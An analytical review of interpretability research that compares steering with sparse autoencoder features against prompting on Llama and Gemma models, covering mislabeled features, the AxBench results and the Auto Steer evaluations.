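*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026), an independent replication, shows how unpredictable the results can be. It tested Anthropic's claims about Claude 3 Sonnet on Llama 3.1 8B, a model open to outsiders, using Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders that covers all 32 layers. The basic results still held up. Raising a coffee feature in layer 18 made the model complete "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita, and lowering it removed coffee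 from a sentence about Swedish breakfasts. Features in the middle layers worked best, which supports Goodfire's choice of layer 19.

Other features did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers lowered it, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin. Raising a tennis feature by 1 changed the model's stated favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and the model named tennis only at 2. A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at a strength of 5 but a cup of hot tea at 6. A pigeon feature made the model name the American robin at every reported strength.

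Ronge and colleagues also found five coffee features in layer 18 alone, and tested whether their labels distinguished them. They chose ten words or phrases to suit each label and compared how active all five features were on each set. The matching feature was the most active for only two of the five sets. The five features look much like Goodfire's echoes, and a user choosing between them by label would be guessing.

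The researchers picked their examples by hand, so the paper cannot show how common such failures are. They also fixed the random seed, and each surprising completion they print is a single sample. A small disturbance can make a model switch from one plausible sport to another, so the switch to soccer may be due to chance rather than the tennis feature. Repeating each prompt with many seeds would have settled this.

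### Detecting a concept and producing it

Some of these failures have a more systematic explanation. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish *input features*, which detect a concept in the text, from *output features*, which make the model produce it. When they strongly raised a Gemma 2 input feature that was active on the word "primary", the model repeated "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". An output feature for hair, at the right strength, made the model write a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

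To measure the difference, they multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's final state into logits, and took the 20 tokens with the highest values. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20. For the output score, they raised the feature strongly on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how prominent the highest-ranked of the 20 became in the model's prediction. This takes only one run of the model per feature.

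Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, most features had high input scores and output scores near zero, and in the last third the pattern was reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both. If the pattern carries over from Gemma to Llama, layer 19 of Llama's 32 falls in this middle range.

Arad and colleagues then steered with the features and counted how many of the expected tokens appeared in each short continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with output scores of at least 0.9. Dropping features that scored below 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of them and raised the average by about 0.4. This test is partly circular, since the output score and the measure of success depend on the same 20 tokens.

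A benchmark gives better evidence. In it, a language model judged whether the steered text contained the concept, was fluent and followed the instruction. For Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the combined benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. These scores are about 1.9 and 1.2 times the paper's own unfiltered results. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement because it compares them with lower scores that other researchers had published.

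Goodfire's attribution method already avoids part of this problem because it selects features by their effect on an output token. Goodfire's feature labels still have the problem, since Claude wrote them from the texts that activate each feature. The output score suits features that promote particular words, but it could miss a feature that changes the tone or structure of a whole reply, which many chat model users want to steer.

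More interpretable features do not seem to solve the problem either. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared autoencoders and found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how interpretable their features were and how much selecting the best features improved steering.

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, chooses features without using their labels. The method records how often each feature is active in examples of the wanted behaviour. It then uses the autoencoder's weights to estimate how adding a given direction would change those frequencies, and picks the combination of features that should bring the model closest to the examples. Morise used it to make Llama 3.1 8B ask seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. For six of the seven, its best result beat that of a method that ranks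 features by their difference in activity. Stronger steering made the intended kind of question more likely but eventually made the text less fluent. A language model judged both the kind of question and the fluency, so the results have the same weakness as the pirate example.

Morise also used the approach to make Llama's replies to jailbreak prompts safer, and inspected the ten most influential features. Four were active on dangerous content or on phrases that signal compliance or refusal. The other six were active on expressions such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", which have no obvious connection to safety. Someone searching a list of labels for words like "harm" or "refusal" would probably have missed these six.

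## Does steering do what prompting cannot?

Goodfire's September 2024 post does not compare steering with prompting. In its summary, Goodfire claimed to have changed the model's output while minimising the loss of performance, but it gave no figure for that loss. When Goodfire released the successor autoencoders in January 2025, it said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored steered replies from 0 to 10 for behaviours such as melancholy and anxiety. It published neither the scores nor a comparison with prompting alone.

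Eric Ho made the case for steering in a post on Goodfire's blog on 20 November 2024, writing that it "enhances rather than replaces" prompting. Developers would still write a careful system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before the user's first message) and would turn to steering when rewording the prompt stopped helping. Ho accepts that steering cannot give a model new knowledge, which requires fine-tuning, but makes the stronger claim that steering can achieve behaviours that prompting cannot.

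### Ho's argument

Ho sees a prompt as an indirect way of activating features. The developer looks for words that will activate the right ones, while steering sets them directly. If so, steering offers something new only when it puts the model into a state that no prompt would produce. It can do this by holding a feature at its maximum on every token or giving it a negative value. These states are also steering's main risk, because the later layers never encountered them in training and may handle them badly.

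Ho's first reason for steering is that features are continuous while prompts are discrete. The evidence is a chart of average reply length at different strengths of steering for conciseness. The chart doesn't compare these with prompted replies, and developers can also vary length by degrees in a prompt, by requesting two sentences, 50 words or slightly more detail.

A continuous control can also have an abrupt effect. In Goodfire's own pirate-speech test, the style took over suddenly. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, found something similar using an autoencoder other than Goodfire's, when trying to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as preoccupied with the Eiffel Tower as Anthropic's steered Claude had been with the Golden Gate Bridge. At a strength of 8, the model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure, and at 11 it produced gibberish. When asked for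 business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the tower at 11. A strength tuned on one of these questions would therefore have been wrong for the other.

The highest value Louapre had recorded for this feature was 4.77. Steering strengths below 5 had almost no effect, and 8.5 worked best on average. Goodfire's preview did not let users raise a feature above its highest recorded value, so a feature like this one would have seemed not to work.

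Steering also seems to become less effective relative to prompting as the wanted behaviour becomes more specific. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares prompting with several kinds of steering vectors, which are directions that researchers compute from examples rather than take from an autoencoder. Steering matched or beat prompting on the coarsest behaviours but did much worse at the two finer levels, where prompting worked about as well as it had on the coarsest. This does not directly refute Ho, because the specificity of a behaviour is different from its degree, but it is evidence against the idea that steering gives finer control in general.

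Ho next argues that a company with ten customer segments, each wanting a different level of conciseness and technical detail, could create personas by adjusting a few features for each user instead of maintaining ten prompts. Ho gives no measurements for this, and a developer could get much the same convenience from one prompt template with two variable sentences, without calibrating steering strengths.

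Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, did measure personas, using steering vectors on Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model gave replies a score out of 100 for how well they showed each of 50 behaviours. For personality traits such as extraversion, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For recognisable characters such as pirates and vegan advocates, steering scored 67.1 and prompting 88.7. For public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a model's disposition but cannot supply the knowledge that a character needs. Coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting, although the steering average may include runs where the steering was too strong. One caption names the much larger Llama 2 70B as the prompted model, which, if correct, would make the comparison unfair to steering.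 Ho's segments differ in style rather than identity, so they may be closer to the cases where steering did well.

### "Conscious Llama"

Ho's example of a behaviour beyond the ordinary model is "Conscious Llama", shown in a single screenshot. It compares a steered Llama with an unsteered one that had no special instructions. To show that steering was necessary, Goodfire would have had to try to get the same behaviour by prompting, and it published no such attempt.

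Prompts can produce this kind of talk in other models. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven GPT, Claude and Gemini models, without mentioning consciousness, to focus on their own focusing, then asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. The models described an experience in 66 to 100 per cent of trials. A prompt to generate ideas about consciousness, which looks like the more obvious approach, drew almost no such reports from six of the seven; the exception, Claude 4 Opus, reported experiences even with no preparation. It is therefore hard to show that prompting cannot produce a behaviour, because the prompt that works may not be the one a developer would try first.

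Berg and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's features for deception and role-play. After the self-focus prompt, they asked the model whether it was conscious. It said yes in 96 per cent of trials with these features turned down and in 16 per cent with them turned up. With the other prompts, steering in either direction produced no reports of experience. Steering had a large effect, but only with the self-focus prompt, which fits Ho's more modest claim that steering enhances prompting. These were not the features behind "Conscious Llama". The researchers do not treat the answers as evidence that the model is conscious.

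### Testing Auto Steer against a prompt

Goodfire found it hard to pick the right features and strengths in a model as large as Llama 3.3 70B, so it built Auto Steer, which picks them from a short description such as "be funny". According to its documentation, *Auto Steer*, the tool generates examples of text with and without the behaviour, finds the features that best distinguish the two sets, and works out a value for each feature. It then returns a list of edits to apply while the model runs.

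*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compared this tool with prompting on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. It tested 14 behaviours, including "funny", "concise" and "misleading and ambiguous". The 171 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with three from each of its 57 subjects. Each model answered every question under four conditions: with no behaviour requested (the control), with the request in the prompt, with Auto Steer, and with both. The models wrote out their reasoning before choosing an answer, and GPT-4o-mini scored that reasoning out of 5 for coherence and for how well it showed the behaviour.

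| | Control | Prompting | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | | |
| Behaviour (out of 5) | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| Coherence (out of 5) | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
| Correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | | | | |
| Behaviour (out of 5) | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| Coherence (out of 5) | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| Correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

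Auto Steer scored higher than prompting on behaviour in both models, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 20 percentage points and about halved its coherence score. Ho recommends steering on top of a good prompt, so the last column is the fairest test of Goodfire's position. In the smaller model, adding Auto Steer to the prompt raised the behaviour score by 0.88 and cut accuracy by 13 points. In the larger model, it raised behaviour by only 0.23 and cut accuracy by 8 points.

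The averages combine behaviours with very different results. Answers to academic questions are already professional and analytical, so steering had little to add. Humour and emotion were almost absent from the control answers and rose to between 4 and 5 under Auto Steer in most cases, but steering for them also caused some of the largest losses in accuracy and coherence. Steering the 8B model to be funny cut its accuracy to 32.2 per cent and its coherence to 1.4. Steering it to be educational cut accuracy to 24.7 per cent, about the same as guessing among four options. For conciseness, Ho's own example, accuracy stayed at 60.8 per cent.

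Some of the drop in accuracy may not reflect lost knowledge, because Sprejer and colleagues marked an answer wrong if the model left out the required answer tag, which happened mostly in incoherent replies. A wrong answer might also count as a success for "misleading and ambiguous", but that is only one of the 14 behaviours. Even if the 8B model had got every question wrong for that behaviour, the average would have fallen by less than 5 points.

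The prompting condition was probably weak, since asking the 70B model for a behaviour raised its score by only 0.02. Sprejer's earlier week-long project, *Mind the Coherence Gap*, used open-ended requests such as "Write a story about a cat" instead of exam questions. In that project, prompting matched or beat Auto Steer for most behaviours, and Auto Steer again made replies less coherent. Auto Steer's lead on behaviour may therefore depend on the task, though Goodfire also updated its software between the two studies.

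The earlier project also tried a simpler way of choosing features. Sprejer searched for the ten features most relevant to a behaviour and had Llama 3.3 70B pick three and set their strengths. On the 70B model, this generally beat Auto Steer on both behaviour and coherence, so some of Auto Steer's poor results may come from how it selects features and strengths.

Sprejer and colleagues tested only the default strength. Most customers would have used that setting, but a weaker one might have kept most of the behaviour with less harm to performance. They call the trade-off "fundamental", but testing one strength on one benchmark cannot establish that. A language model also did all the scoring of behaviour and coherence. The results are also weak evidence about the September preview, which had an earlier autoencoder and no Auto Steer.

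Neither test included a user trying to undo the requested behaviour. Steering might have an advantage there, because a steered feature keeps acting on every token even when a later message contradicts the system prompt. A commenter on *Mind the Coherence Gap* raised this possibility and wanted clear evidence for or against it. When Goodfire launched its programming interface, it described a version of Llama that turned up a refusal feature whenever it detected a jailbreak. Goodfire tested this version on prompts from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak dataset, and claimed much greater resistance with no loss of performance, but it did not describe a comparison with a well-written prompt.

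### AxBench and the reply to it

A broader challenge had appeared in January 2025. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared ways of making Google's Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their replies. They tested two layers in each of two models, with 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, the model responded to ordinary instructions, and a judge model gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

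$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{i} + \frac{1}{f}}$$

Here $c$, $i$ and $f$ are the scores for concept, instruction and fluency. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model that talks only about the concept gets no credit.

Prompting averaged 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, scored 0.615. Difference-in-means, which steers along the difference between average activations with and without the concept, scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.165. Wu and colleagues chose the best steering strength for each concept, so poor calibration is unlikely to explain the low steering scores. The gap between prompting and autoencoders was larger in the bigger model, where prompting scored about 1.07 and autoencoders scored 0.14 to 0.19.

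The same benchmark also gives a reason not to dismiss steering itself. ReFT-r1, a method introduced with the benchmark, also adds a single direction for each concept, but learns it from labelled examples. It averaged 0.543, more than three times the autoencoders' score. Much of the autoencoders' problem therefore comes from the directions they provide and how people choose among them.

Wu and colleagues did not test Goodfire's autoencoders or any Llama model. They took their concepts from automatic labels for the autoencoder's features, and they partly blame these labels for the result. The labels tend to describe particular tokens rather than broader ideas. A wrong label puts only the autoencoder at a disadvantage, because a user can still prompt the model for what the label describes, while steering with the feature will produce something else. The researchers tried to correct for this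 by picking the feature that best detected each concept in labelled text, but the score fell slightly, to 0.157. This fits Arad and colleagues' finding that features which detect a concept often do not produce it.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) responded in *Steering LLMs?* by replacing the labels with the topic tags that users give questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured how often it was active in each post and found the tag that this activity predicted best. After dropping rare tags and features with little effect on output, they kept the 50 best feature-tag pairs. They then steered Gemma 2 9B at two layers, choosing a strength for each pair.

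With labels from several of the forums, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench. It still trailed prompting, which also did better with the simpler labels. The gap mostly closed when the researchers looked only at whether the concept appeared, so steering fell short mainly on fluency and following the instruction. In one example, a model with a "China" feature turned up was asked what to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and recommended the sights of Beijing, which earned it full marks for the concept and none for following the instruction.

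Jørgensen and Hansen present setting a separate strength for each feature as a change from AxBench, but Wu and colleagues report having already done this. The improvement more likely comes from the new labels and from a difference in what the two studies tested. Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from the whole list, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept the pairs that looked most promising. Their result shows that an autoencoder contains some features that steer well, but a developer usually starts with a particular behaviour in mind, and there may be no feature that steers well for that behaviour. Jørgensen and Hansen also tried Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a public set of autoencoders and could not steer it well.

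Louapre's Eiffel Tower study compared prompting and steering on that model, using the AxBench measure with a different judge. On 400 instructions, a system prompt requiring a reference to the tower scored 1.67, and basic steering scored 0.44. Fixing the feature at a set value, instead of adding to its existing value, made the tower appear more often. A lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated words made the text more fluent. Steering eight features across four layers added little, perhaps because they duplicated one another. None of these changes brought steering level with the prompt. The study tested only one concept, which is easy to ask for in a prompt. Louapre also noticed that the prompted model seemed to mention the tower just to satisfy the instruction, which the scores do not penalise.

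### Steering as a test of what a feature means

Jørgensen and Hansen do not recommend steering for products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model, and think prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train models to follow instructions. But they defend steering as a research method. A label based on the texts that activate a feature may reflect a quirk of those texts, and another dataset might suggest a different label. If turning up a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball in reply to unrelated requests, that is evidence for the label that does not depend on the original texts.

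Their own results support this use. When they dropped the filter that checked a feature's effect on output and chose features only by where they were active, steering worked nearly as well. Most of these features did what their labels suggested, at least when someone turned them up much further than usual. This doesn't show how much the model relies on the same features when nobody is steering it. Prompting can't show what any single feature does, even under steering, because asking a model to write about baseball changes a great many features at once.
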